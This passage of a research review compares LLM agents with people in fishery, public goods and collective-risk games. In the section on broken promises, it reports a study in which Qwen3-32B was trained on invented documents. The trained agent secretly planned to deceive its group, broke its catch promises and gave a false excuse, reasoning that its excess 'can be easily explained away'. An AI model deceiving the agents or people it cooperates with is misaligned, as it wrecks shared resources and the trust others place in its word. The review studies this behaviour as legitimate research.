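That method has two parts, and the agents did worse across the three settings when Yuan and colleagues removed either. Without the part that checks whether the work is already divided among the agents, they tended to share out the whole stock instead of the half that can grow back. To save a lake, the agents therefore have to limit the total catch as well as divide it fairly.

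### Newer models in the same lake

Newer models have long since replaced those in the 2024 results. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reran the fishery, with discussion, three times for each older model it covered. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o again lasted the year, and the weaker models again failed within two months. Of the newly tested models, DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, caught 99.5% of the best possible harvest, while GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake at once.

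Performance still depended on the story used to present the game. The same study also tested a version it treats as mathematically equivalent, in which agents share a house and have to clear out trash that keeps building up. Eight of eleven models kept the house livable in every run, including Llama-2-13B and GPT-4o-mini, neither of which had sustained the lake past the first month. The study compares this to loss aversion, the human tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A simpler explanation may be that some models tend to name large numbers, which would deplete the lake but keep the house clean even if the model understood neither game.

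Prompts in Japanese made less difference. DeepSeek-V3 still lasted the year and GPT-4o lasted eleven months, although DeepSeek-V3's efficiency fell to 72%.

By 2026, some mid-sized open models could also manage the lake. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) used five groups of Qwen3-32B agents as a reference for other experiments, and all five lasted twelve months. In groups with one differently trained member, the four reference agents each took 10 tons in the first month, before anyone had spoken. That is the equal share that keeps a full lake full. A second open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, depleted the lake about half the time.

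| Model | Study | Discussion | Runs lasting 12 months | Average months | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | Piatti and colleagues, 2024 | yes | 0 of 5 | 1 | 17% |
| GPT-4 | the same | yes | 1 of 5 | 5.2 | 27% |
| Claude 3 Opus | the same | yes | 3 of 5 | 9.6 | 47% |
| GPT-4o | the same | yes | 5 of 5 | 12 | 59% |
| GPT-4-turbo | the same | yes | 5 of 5 | 12 | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | *Reproducibility Study*, 2025 | yes | none | 1 | 17% |
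| GPT-4-turbo | the same | yes | 3 of 3 | 12 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | the same | yes | all | 12 | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Yuan and colleagues, 2026 | no | – | about 5.6 | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | Kumar and colleagues, 2026 | yes | 5 of 5 | 12 | – |

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The newest model in the table is mid-sized, and its agents could not communicate, so the table probably understates what current agents can do. The table also does not isolate the effect of discussion in 2026, because the silent and talking groups used different models.

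*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* tests newer models, including GPT-4.1. Its results do not fit the table because it reports one combined score, based mostly on survival and over-use. A perfect year scores 100, and a group that shares out the whole lake equally in month one scores about 17. The agents could talk, but the study first told them how they felt about one another. Groups of three GPT-4.1 agents scored 81 points higher when every pair felt affection for each other than when every pair felt hostility, which is nearly the whole gap between emptying the lake in month one and a perfect year.

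For GPT-4.1 in groups of five, describing the agents' relations as affectionate barely raised scores compared with saying nothing about feelings, while describing them as hostile lowered scores substantially. Neutral descriptions also did harm. In groups of three, they lowered scores in 11 of 12 comparisons with prompts that left relations out. Survival rates therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, and even a sentence that sounds harmless can change them.

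### Agents and people on one scale

The lake results can be scored on the same scale as the grid game, which counts only what a group gained beyond taking everything at once. Emptying the lake immediately yields 100 tons and fishing at the sustainable limit all year yields 600, so the table below shows how much of the extra 500 tons each group caught. The Indiana figures are again efficiencies.

| Players | Without talk | With talk |
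|---|---|---|
| People, grid game | 13–15% | 47–59% |
| People, Indiana game | −3% to 37% | 62% to nearly 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plain instructions | 25% | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 36% |
| GPT-4o | – | 51% |
| GPT-4-turbo | – | 89–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | 99% |

The eight models that failed in month one in 2024 score zero, slightly below people who could not talk. Those people are the right comparison because the models never reached their first conversation. GPT-4o did about as well as people who could talk in the grid game, but it fell short for a different reason. People took tokens too early or someone broke an agreement, whereas GPT-4o left fish in the lake that it could safely have caught. GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 did better than the grid players and about as well as the best Indiana groups.

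The lake is an easier problem than the grid. Its agents get the exact stock every month and a regrowth rule that reduces the problem to one division. The prompt also works through an example in which five fishers catch 30 tons and the lake recovers fully. Grid players had to judge regrowth by eye while moving a figure with the arrow keys. The closest human match for difficulty is the 10-token Indiana game, where players had the payoff formula and tables of results. Players who talked to each other in that game came close to 100% too, so the table doesn't show that the best agents of 2024 and 2025 were better conservationists than people.

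Without communication, the agents look stronger compared with people. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained somewhat more than grid players did under the same condition. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o lasted the full twelve months, while people in the grid game fell far short of that. Arithmetic may again explain part of the agents' advantage, since an agent that can work out a share of 10 tons has an obvious number to settle on, and grid players had no such number.

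The incentives differ as well. Grid players earned money and knew that each period would end after four minutes, which gave them a reason to take everything in the final seconds. GovSim's agents earned nothing and were not told that the run would end after twelve months.

The small number of runs also limits what we can conclude from the agent results. Piatti and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to zero. Some randomness remains, but five runs at that setting are closer to one group observed five times than to five groups of different people. Even if the runs were fully independent, a model whose groups deplete the lake 45% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of sustaining it in all five runs. Cost is probably one reason for the small number of runs, because a year of fishing cost about $5 with GPT-4o and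 $30 with GPT-4.

### Promises made in the chat

People in the Indiana experiments broke their agreements at 5% of opportunities when they had 10 tokens each and at 13% when they had 25. None of the GovSim studies gives an equivalent count for ordinary models, but Piatti and colleagues (2024) report that most conversations settled on the sustainable catch or less. With discussion, fewer than 1% of the catches by GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o in the lake exceeded the sustainable catch, so breaches large enough to threaten the stock must have been rare. Smaller breaches could have been common, because an agent could promise 8 tons and take 10 without overfishing.

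The agents also could less easily cheat unnoticed. The Mayor reported each fisher's catch, whereas Indiana players who could only talk learned only the group's total. Piatti and colleagues classed between two thirds and four fifths of the agents' messages in the lake scenario as negotiation, and at most 2% as excuses or punishment.

*Reproducibility Study* tested whether an agreement could restrain an agent that had already overfished. It put one GPT-4o-mini agent among four agents running stronger models. In one conversation printed in the paper, GPT-4o-mini has caught 20 tons, a DeepSeek-V3 agent proposes a limit of 10 tons each, and GPT-4o-mini accepts if the others do the same. In these groups, GPT-4o-mini cut its catch after talking. When the other four agents were DeepSeek-V3, the lake lasted the full year in every run, but when they were GPT-4-turbo, it lasted 3.7 months on average.

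That failure may have happened simply because every agent kept to an agreed limit. After a first catch of 60 tons, a limit of 10 tons each is already too high, and a group that keeps to it empties the lake in month four, about when the GPT-4-turbo groups lost theirs. The DeepSeek-V3 agents caught less than the sustainable amount when the stock needed to recover. Agents therefore need to adjust their agreed limit to the size of the stock as well as keep to it.

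The fishery could also survive only a limited number of heavy fishers. When two of the five agents were GPT-4o-mini, one run in three lasted the year. When three were, the group caught all the fish in the first month, before any agent could propose anything.

Some agents make agreements they don't intend to keep. Kumar and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports that described most users of AI as exploiting other people. They then put one such copy in a group with four reference agents. None of the 15 groups lasted the year, and they survived 3.7 months on average. In every run, the trained agent privately planned in its first month to mislead the others. After promising to limit its harvest, it took more than it had promised in 82% of the months that followed.

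In one run, the trained agent, playing Luke, took 30 tons of fish in the first month and agreed to take 10 in the next. Before the second harvest, it decided in a private note to take 12, because such a small excess "can be easily explained away". It then told the others that it had been making up for "a few months where I played it too safe", though it had fished only once before. In month four, it took 15 of the last 30 tons, and the fish stock collapsed.

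Part of the damage in these experiments could come from the extra training, whatever its content. Groups made up only of copies trained on the opposite message, that users mostly want to help others, lasted the year in only 6 of 15 runs. Groups of the reference model, which had no training on invented documents, lasted the year in all five. But when one copy trained on the opposite message joined four reference agents, 14 of 15 groups survived. The contrast with the 15 failures in groups with an antisocial agent suggests that those groups failed because of what that agent had learned.

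Instructing an agent to be greedy did less harm than training agents to be greedy, at least in the lake. In 2024 Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a newcomer prompted not to care whether any fish remained. The lake survived all five runs, though the catches became less equal. In one run the newcomer took a large first catch, then took less after the others objected. The pasture and the river collapsed in every run. In the grid game, people's agreements also failed when one or two members ignored them.

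### Larger groups

Five fishers can hold one another to account by name, but in a group of hundreds, each member's effect on the stock is too small for anyone to notice, including that member. Willis and colleagues studied groups of 4 to 256 players, using strategies that Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini had written in advance as code. The programs could not communicate, and they received only the number of players who had shown restraint in the previous round. The right comparison is therefore with human groups that could not talk, and the closest match is the Indiana players who learned only their group's total.

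Their resource game offers two choices each round. With n players, restraint takes 1/(2n) of the stock and intensive harvesting takes 1/n. If everyone shows restraint, half the stock remains and a full stock recovers completely. The growth rule is

next stock = the smaller of k and R + 2R(1 − R/k)

where R is what remains after the harvest and k is the capacity, set at four units per player.

When the stock is full, a player gets 2 units by showing restraint and 4 by harvesting intensively, regardless of group size. The later loss from intensive harvesting depends on group size. In a group of four, one player who harvests intensively once lowers the next stock from 16 to 13.5. If everyone shows restraint from then on, the stock recovers slowly, and each player, including the one who harvested intensively, loses about 0.7 units in total. In a group of 256, each player loses less than 0.01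 units from the same act. The group as a whole loses 2 to 3 units in both cases, but in the large group the other players bear almost all of the loss.

Willis and colleagues then simulated users who copy whatever earns more. They asked each model for strategies under two attitudes, collective and selfish, and gave each of 512 users one combination of model and attitude. The users played in groups of 4 or 64 and tended to switch to the combination of a higher-earning peer. With groups of 64, the populations moved towards mostly selfish strategies and low earnings for everyone.

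The selfishness came from the instructions, so the result shows how competition affects a mixed population but little about how these models would harvest if left to choose. It also covers two games besides the resource game, in which the collective and selfish strategies from Claude and Gemini were less distinct than elsewhere. Because the programs could not communicate, the experiment does not show whether an agreement could keep 64 agents cooperating, as it sometimes does with five.

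## Why people's contributions fall over the rounds and agents' often do not

People's contributions in a public goods game usually fall over the rounds, even though nothing runs out and a group could give as much in the last round as in the first. In the standard four-player game, people give about half of their 20 tokens at first and only a few by the tenth round. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) cites surveys by Ledyard, Zelmer and Chaudhuri for the general pattern. It also cites a comparison of 237 games in which contributions fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points of the endowment per round, or about half a token for a player with 20 tokens.

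Contributions can fall much faster. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, studied 140 students in Zurich, who started at about 8 tokens and gave 0.64 fewer each round. A group of 96 people in St. Gallen cut their contributions by 0.91 tokens a round, almost twice the average for the 237 games. The most detailed study of agents uses the St. Gallen group as its human baseline, and that choice explains part of the gap it finds between people and agents.

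The Nash equilibrium of zero contributions fits neither the generous start nor the slow decline, and researchers still disagree about what causes them.

### Learning and restarts

Contributions may fall because people start out confused and gradually learn that keeping tokens pays more. In 1988 the economist James Andreoni tested this by restarting a finished game. People who had learned that giving costs them money should not forget it when a new game begins, but contributions went back up. Fischbacher and Gächter take this as evidence against learning as the only cause. Andreoni later attributed the decline to "frustrated attempts at kindness".

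In *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026) found the same rebound outside the laboratory. They followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone, typically with five members, for up to five years. Each group owed a monthly payment, and if it failed to repay the whole loan, every member lost access to further credit. A member could pay less and hope that the others would cover the rest. Among groups that went on to another loan, the share of the payment made within 30 days fell by 0.64 percentage points a month, then rose by 4.24 points when the next loan began. The decline was faster after each restart. Borrowers told interviewers that they had become "relaxed" or "tired of paying".

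People on their fourth loan already knew how the arrangement worked, so learning the rules can't easily explain their decline. But the lender briefed each group on its duties before a new loan, and the loan brought fresh money. The incentives also differ from those in the laboratory game. A borrower may gain by paying if the payment saves the group's credit, whereas a laboratory player always gets back less from a token in the pot than they put in. The study shows that cooperation can decline and recover among experienced people, but not how much of the laboratory decline has the same cause.

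### Giving a little less than the others

Fischbacher and Gächter attribute the decline to imperfect conditional cooperation, in which people respond to what others give but don't fully match it. To measure this, they used a method they had introduced with Ernst Fehr in 2001. Each student filled in a 21-row table, stating how much they would give if the other three group members gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. In each group, one randomly chosen member's table determined that member's actual contribution, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

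Of the students, 55% gave more when the others gave more, and 23% entered zero in every row. Another 12% raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them, and 10% fitted none of these patterns. Averaged over everyone, the answers came close to a straight line:

own contribution = 0.96 + 0.425 × the others' average

If the others give 10 tokens each, the average student gives about 5.2.

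The same students also played ten ordinary rounds, with groups randomly reshuffled each round. In each round they stated what they expected the others to give, and they earned a little extra for accurate guesses. Each expectation was a mixture of their previous expectation and what they had just seen, with somewhat more weight on the previous expectation.

Fischbacher and Gächter then simulated the game to find which part of this process produces the decline. When the simulated players exactly matched what they expected from others, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens. When the simulation used the students' own tables, contributions fell much as they had in the real sessions. The decline was nearly the same when identical players all followed the average line, except that it levelled off towards the end. Free-riders speed up the decline, but contributions would still fall in a group without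 any.

### Confusion about what pays

Burton-Chellew and Guérin doubt that such tables measure a wish to be fair. In their experiment at the University of Lausanne, 616 people first played one round with three computer players that chose at random. The researchers told participants that no other person would gain or lose from this round. Even so, 82% contributed something, and the average contribution was 41% of the endowment. When the same people began playing with one another, they contributed only a little more, between 47% and 49% in the main conditions.

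They then played nine rounds in fixed groups of four, and the feedback after each round depended on the group. The first and last rates in this table are calculated from the differences between conditions that Burton-Chellew and Guérin report.

| Feedback after each round | Groups | Change per round, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | −1.0 |
| Contributions in the group | 53 | −1.9 |
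| Own earnings | 40 | −3.6 |
| Both | 40 | −3.4 |

Showing players their earnings as well as the group's contributions made contributions fall almost twice as fast, even though anyone who understands the rules can work out their earnings from the contributions. Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that most players are self-interested and need to see their earnings to discover that giving doesn't pay. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (2022) supports part of this conclusion, since people in that study also moved towards the most profitable choice when their partners were computers playing at random.

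The evidence against conditional cooperation is weaker. Contributions still fell from 47% to 29% over the nine rounds in groups that saw only contributions. This decline was not significantly faster than in groups without feedback, but there were only 21 groups without feedback, and the margin of error includes an effect of about two points a round, which would be most of the average decline in the 237 games. In a survey after the game, 54% said they had wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, while 40% chose equal outcomes or the good of the group.

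Wang and colleagues (2024) argued that confusion cannot explain cooperation. They made players pass a quiz first and found that 4% or fewer misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that 74% of the players in one of the two experiments had still answered wrongly when asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what others give. (It doesn't, since each token returns 0.4 whatever the others give.) Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, pointed out that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with less instruction, and that their players also gave substantial amounts to computers.

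Researchers also disagree about whether conditional cooperation is a stable preference. Fischbacher and Gächter's students gave similar answers whether they filled in the table before or after ten rounds of play. But Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, concluded that changing beliefs alone cannot explain the decline. Burton-Chellew and Guérin cite their work as evidence that the preference itself weakens with experience. Partial matching and learning from earnings could both be causing the decline, since each would lower contributions even without the other.

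### Qwen 2.5 and the St. Gallen group

Agents in a repeated game usually get all the information that speeds up the decline in people's contributions. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft from June, the agents' contributions did not fall even though the prompt listed the agent's contribution, the other three contributions and the agent's earnings for every earlier round.

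Teo used Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Combining these with five temperatures, two levels of numerical precision, three wordings of the game and two kinds of training gave 360 settings. In each setting, 24 groups of four copies played the standard ten-round game, to match the 96 people in St. Gallen whom Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter studied for a 2008 paper.

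| Players | Change per round, all settings (tokens) | Last-round contribution, neutral wording (tokens) | Response to one more token from each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | +0.24 | 9.8 | – |
| 1.5B | +0.13 | 13.0 | 0.12–0.23 |
| 3B | +0.19 | 11.5 | – |
| 7B | +0.13 | 15.6 | 0.25–0.34 |
| 14B | +0.16 | 12.5 | – |
| 32B | +0.15 | 8.0 | 0.47–0.70 |
| People | −0.91 | about 3 | 0.5–0.7 |

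The last-round figures for the models cover only the instruction-tuned versions. The last column comes from a separate test, in which Teo told three of the models how much the other players would give and recorded their replies, much as the Zurich students filled in their tables. The human range in that column covers only conditional cooperators, so it is higher than the 0.425 that Fischbacher and Gächter found for their whole sample.

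None of the settings behaved like people, even when taken individually rather than averaged. The steepest fall in any setting was 0.63 tokens a round, and the few settings where contributions fell at all used the 3B model with a wording that stressed competition. Larger models started at about the same level as smaller ones but contributed less in the second half of the game.

The kind of training had the largest effect on first-round contributions. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests. The instruction-tuned versions contributed more in the first round and somewhat more after that, but their contributions rose less over the rounds. Teo suggests that instruction tuning inclines a model to cooperate. Some of the difference could also come from the prompts, because instruction-tuned models were asked to decide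 how many tokens to contribute, whereas base models had to complete a sentence that broke off after "participant P1 places".

Teo also varied what the agents knew about the length of the game. The instruction-tuned 32B model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when each round had an 80% chance of leading to another than when the prompt set a limit of ten rounds, a difference in the direction game theory predicts. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model contributed as before at four of the five temperatures, although defection in the last round was common in a benchmark of 25 other models.

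Teo concludes from this that the models are static, meaning that each one recognises the type of game, uses a level of strategic reasoning that its training associates with that type, and keeps to it without revising its view of the other players.

### How a human-like response can keep contributions up

The 32B model responded to others' contributions about as strongly as human conditional cooperators do, yet its contributions didn't decline. This can happen even if the model adjusts to the others in every round, because where a group ends up depends on both how much more a player gives for each extra token the others give and how much the player gives when the others give nothing.

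Suppose that every player gives *a* tokens plus *b* times what the others gave on average in the last round. If the group settles at some level *c*, then everyone gives *c* and sees the others give *c*, so

c = a + bc, and therefore c = a / (1 − b)

With *b* = 0.6, contributions settle at 5 / 0.4 = 12.5 tokens if *a* = 5 and at zero if *a* = 0. The table shows groups that start at 10 tokens each. The last row uses the average line from Zurich.

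| Rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 5, b = 0.6 | 10 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 12.2 | 12.5 | +0.23 |
| a = 0, b = 0.6 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | −0.92 |
| a = 0.96, b = 0.425 | 10 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | −0.66 |

The last column is the slope of a straight line through all ten rounds. The first two rows have the same response to others, but contributions rise in one at a rate within the range of Teo's models and fall in the other about as fast as they did among the people of St. Gallen. The numbers are invented, and the close match is partly luck. Real groups also decline more evenly than this, since people revise their expectations gradually. But the example shows that we can't tell from a measured response of 0.6 whether contributions will rise or fall.

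Teo reports the response to one more token but not *a*, the amount the model gives when the others give nothing, so the explanation remains untested for Qwen 2.5. The data should already exist, because the test included that case. The 32B model gave an average of 8 tokens in the last round. If its groups had settled by then, a response between 0.47 and 0.70 predicts that it gives 2.4 to 4.2 tokens when the others give none, whereas the average student in Zurich would give about 1.

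If the model's actual answer is near zero, the illustration fails and Teo's account gains support, because the model would be cutting its contribution when asked about free-riders but not when playing a game. A more direct test would put one agent in a group with three scripted players who never contribute. An agent that responds to others would soon cut its contributions to *a*, while one that doesn't would keep giving about 8 tokens. Asking the agent each round what it expects the others to do would also show whether its expectations change.

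### Models whose contributions do fall

Other models' contributions have also fallen in similar games. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had groups of ten agents play ten rounds with a marginal return of 0.3. Without any help, the agents typically gave about 55% of what they had at first and less over time. GPT-4.1's contributions started highest and fell fastest. The table shows both these results and the human ones in percentage points of the amount a player could give. The GPT-4.1 and Gemini figures are sums of coefficients from Hu and colleagues' regression, for groups that saw only the average contribution.

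| Players | Change per round, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| People, 237 games | −2.4 |
| People, Zurich | −3.2 |
| People, St. Gallen | −4.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, by model size | +0.6 to +1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.3 |

GPT-4.1's contributions declined about as fast as those of the people in St. Gallen, and DeepSeek-V3's about as fast as those of the students in Zurich. But human players normally receive the same number of tokens each round, while Hu and colleagues' agents carried their wealth forward. The game also tripled whatever went into the pot. The agents cut back even though a group that always gave everything would have turned 10 tokens each into about 590,000 each over ten rounds.

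The agents also reacted to the other players in their group. When Hu and colleagues replaced one of the ten agents with a program that always gave everything, the estimated decline almost disappeared, and with two such programs contributions rose. Showing each agent's contribution to the whole group had about the same effect as one such program. Teo's description of a player that keeps its contribution steady whatever happens therefore doesn't fit these agents. In a final game with strangers, however, agents that had played with the generous programs gave no more than others.

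Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, ran 20-round games in which each player received 10 new points per round. Groups of four copies of Llama 4 Maverick, prompted with only the rules, ended up giving almost nothing. In a two-player game, GPT-4o kept its contributions level or raised them when its prompt was neutral or asked it to prioritise mutual benefit, no matter how its partner, Claude Sonnet 4, played. But players lost less by giving in that game, because the pot was split between only two players and each point returned 0.8 to the giver, compared with 0.4 in the group of four.

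A model's average can also stay flat while its agents change their behaviour. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) put four GPT-4o-mini agents in each game and told two that it was called the "Teamwork Game" and the other two the "Taxation Game". Over five rounds, the first pair's contributions fell from 75% of their money to 55%, while the second pair's rose from 30% to 45%. The average for all four fell only from 52.5% to 50%. Sreedhar and colleagues interpret the two pairs' changes as the effect of the name wearing off. But the pairs were playing together, so each may instead have been moving towards what it saw the other contribute, as conditional cooperators would.

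The evidence for flat or rising contributions is therefore strongest for Qwen 2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters, in groups of identical copies. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash show a similar pattern under particular conditions. The evidence does not extend to GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 4 Maverick, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also found gradual decline as one of four patterns in a game with rewards and punishment. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results do not show whether the strongest models of late 2026 would keep their contributions steady in the standard game.

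## Whether cooperation responds to risk and to partners

In a public goods game, contributing always costs the giver money, so an agent that keeps contributing might be generous, confused or following a habit. The collective-risk game helps separate these possibilities because an experimenter can change whether contributing is worthwhile by changing only the chance of a disaster. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in 2008 to study why groups fail to prevent dangerous climate change.

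### When the target is worth reaching

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep whatever they did not give. If it holds less, all six lose their remaining units with probability p. Each player's fair share is one sixth of the target, which is 20 units, or 2 a round.

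A group that meets the target exactly keeps 20 units per player. If nobody gives anything, each player expects

(1 − p) × 40

which equals 20 when p = 0.5. At 10% risk, keeping everything is worth 36 units, so the group loses more by paying for safety than by taking its chances. At 90% risk, keeping everything is worth only 4. The social optimum therefore jumps from an empty pot to one of exactly 120 units as the risk passes 50%. Stopping just short is the worst of both, since a pot of 118 units costs almost as much as one of 120 and protects nobody.

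Everyone giving nothing is a Nash equilibrium at every risk below 100%, because one player can add at most 40 units and cannot reach the target alone. From 50% upward, there are also equilibria in which the group meets the target. At 90% risk, a selfish player who expects the other five to give 20 each will also give 20, because that leaves 20 to keep, while giving nothing leaves an expected 4. Even at high risk, cooperation therefore depends on trust, since giving makes sense only for a player who expects the others to give too.

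### What people do

Milinski and colleagues had people play for euros at risks of 10%, 50% and 90%. Half the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* recounts that the money from successful groups bought a newspaper advertisement about climate change, which gave participants a further reason to pay. In a later experiment, reported in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, 60% of 15 six-player groups reached the target in their first game.

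Smaller changes in risk have smaller effects. In *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, a group met its target if its players gave an average of 50 units each. Before the pandemic, people gave an average of about 50.8 units at 90% risk and 48.4 at 60%. The difference is about 5%, but only the average at 90% risk meets the target.

### Five models at eleven levels of risk

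Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games under the 2008 rules with five models of the kind a company might use to run many agents: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. The last two ran without extended reasoning. The agents could not talk, but each saw what every player had given in every earlier round. The standard prompt called the pot a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach 120, but did not say what the player should aim for.

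In self-play, each model played ten games at each of eleven risk levels. The table gives the average number of units per player over a whole game.

| Players | No risk | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 |
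| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 or 20 | 20 |

Four models gave about the fair share at every positive risk. Their average giving differed by at most 0.2 units between risks below 50% and risks of 50% or more. Grok 4.20 gave far more than its share and did not give steadily more as the risk rose. Huynh and colleagues fitted decision trees that predicted between 87% and 99% of each model's moves, and the trees were no less accurate without the risk level as an input.

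The most surprising results are in the first column, where there is no risk and players keep their savings whether or not the group meets the target. A contribution then costs the giver money and helps nobody, yet four of the five models contributed about as much as they did when a disaster was likely. Huynh and colleagues call this near-constant giving a default. They use the term to describe behaviour and make no claim about how the models reason.

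### Success rates and waste

| Players | Target reached, 10% risk | Target reached, 90% risk | Efficiency, 10% risk | Efficiency, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 54% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 100% | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 70% | 55% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0% | 54% | 11% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 100% | 22% | 9% |
| Players who give nothing | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
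| People, 2008 | 0% | 50% | – | – |

Efficiency here is the expected payoff as a share of the best the group could expect. At 90% risk, three models always reached the target, compared with half the human groups, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so without wasting anything. (With ten games per model, GPT-5.6 Luna's 70% is too close to 50% to call.)

At 10% risk, reaching the target of 120 units is a mistake. Every human group fell short of it, so its members gave less than 20 units each on average. Claude, Gemini, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok averaged 20 or more, so they gave more than people did. Whether people could also expect to earn more depends on how much they gave, because a group that misses the target expects more than 20 units per player only if its members gave less than about 17.8 each.

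Models with the same success rate can also differ greatly in how much their players keep. Gemini and Grok both reached the target in all 110 of their self-play games, but Gemini's players kept 20 units on average and Grok's kept 5. Grok's groups typically reached the 120-unit target by about the seventh round, and each player then gave another 13 units. At 90% risk, Grok's players ended with less than they could have expected if nobody had given anything.

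Qwen3-235B also did worse at 90% risk than players who never give, but for a different reason. Its players gave 2 units in almost every round through the ninth, and then 95% of them gave nothing in the tenth. Only 2 of its 110 groups reached the target. All 110 would have reached it if each player had repeated its ninth-round contribution.

### Possible reasons for the constant giving

The prompt included two references to the equal split, one stating that the target meant an average of 2 units per player per round and the other that giving 2 every round would leave a player with 20. Huynh and colleagues deleted both. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same amounts as before, but the deletion raised Qwen3-235B's contributions from 18.4 units to 34.8 and Grok's from 35.3 to 40. Qwen's groups then reached the target in all 30 games instead of none, although their expected payoff fell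 from 10.8 units to 5.2.

Even with the phrases deleted, a model can work out the equal split by dividing 120 by 60, so the split could still influence its choice. Two units is also the middle of the three amounts on offer, so a model drawn to middle options would look like a fair-share player. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, gave 41 open models a version in which the fair share is not the middle option. Ten players could each give from 0 to 10 tokens a round towards a target of 100 over ten rounds, at 50% risk. (The paper puts the fair share at about 1.25 tokens a round, though these numbers imply 1.) The models played at least as far from the group's optimum in this game as in any of the study's five other games. That hints that fair-share play depends on the choices a game offers, but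 many of these models were small, and the score does not show whether they gave too much or too little.

The standard prompt doesn't give the player the goal of making money, which explains much of the giving at zero risk. Without that goal, a contribution isn't a waste. Replacing the language about climate, disaster and what the group "must" do changed little, and four models still gave at least 18 units when there was no risk. Huynh and colleagues then added to the prompt that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff".

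| Model, with the goal stated | No risk | 10% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The condition with a selfish goal is the closer match to a laboratory experiment. Three models now gave almost nothing at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at 10% risk and the fair share at 90%. None of Luna's groups reached the target at 10% risk, so the 7.7 units it gave there were wasted. Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording of the goal and did not test a goal of doing well for the group, so the change could come from having any goal or from having a selfish one.

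Claude and Gemini, which gave nearly nothing at zero risk and the fair share at 10%, now look like players who badly want to avoid losing everything. Huynh and colleagues calculated how strong that wish would have to be. In a standard model of risk aversion, a player values a final sum w at

w^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

where γ (below 1 here) measures the dislike of risk. At γ = 0 only the average matters. To prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40, a player needs a γ of at least 0.85. From 1 upward, the prospect of ending with nothing is infinitely bad, and any positive risk makes the fair share preferable.

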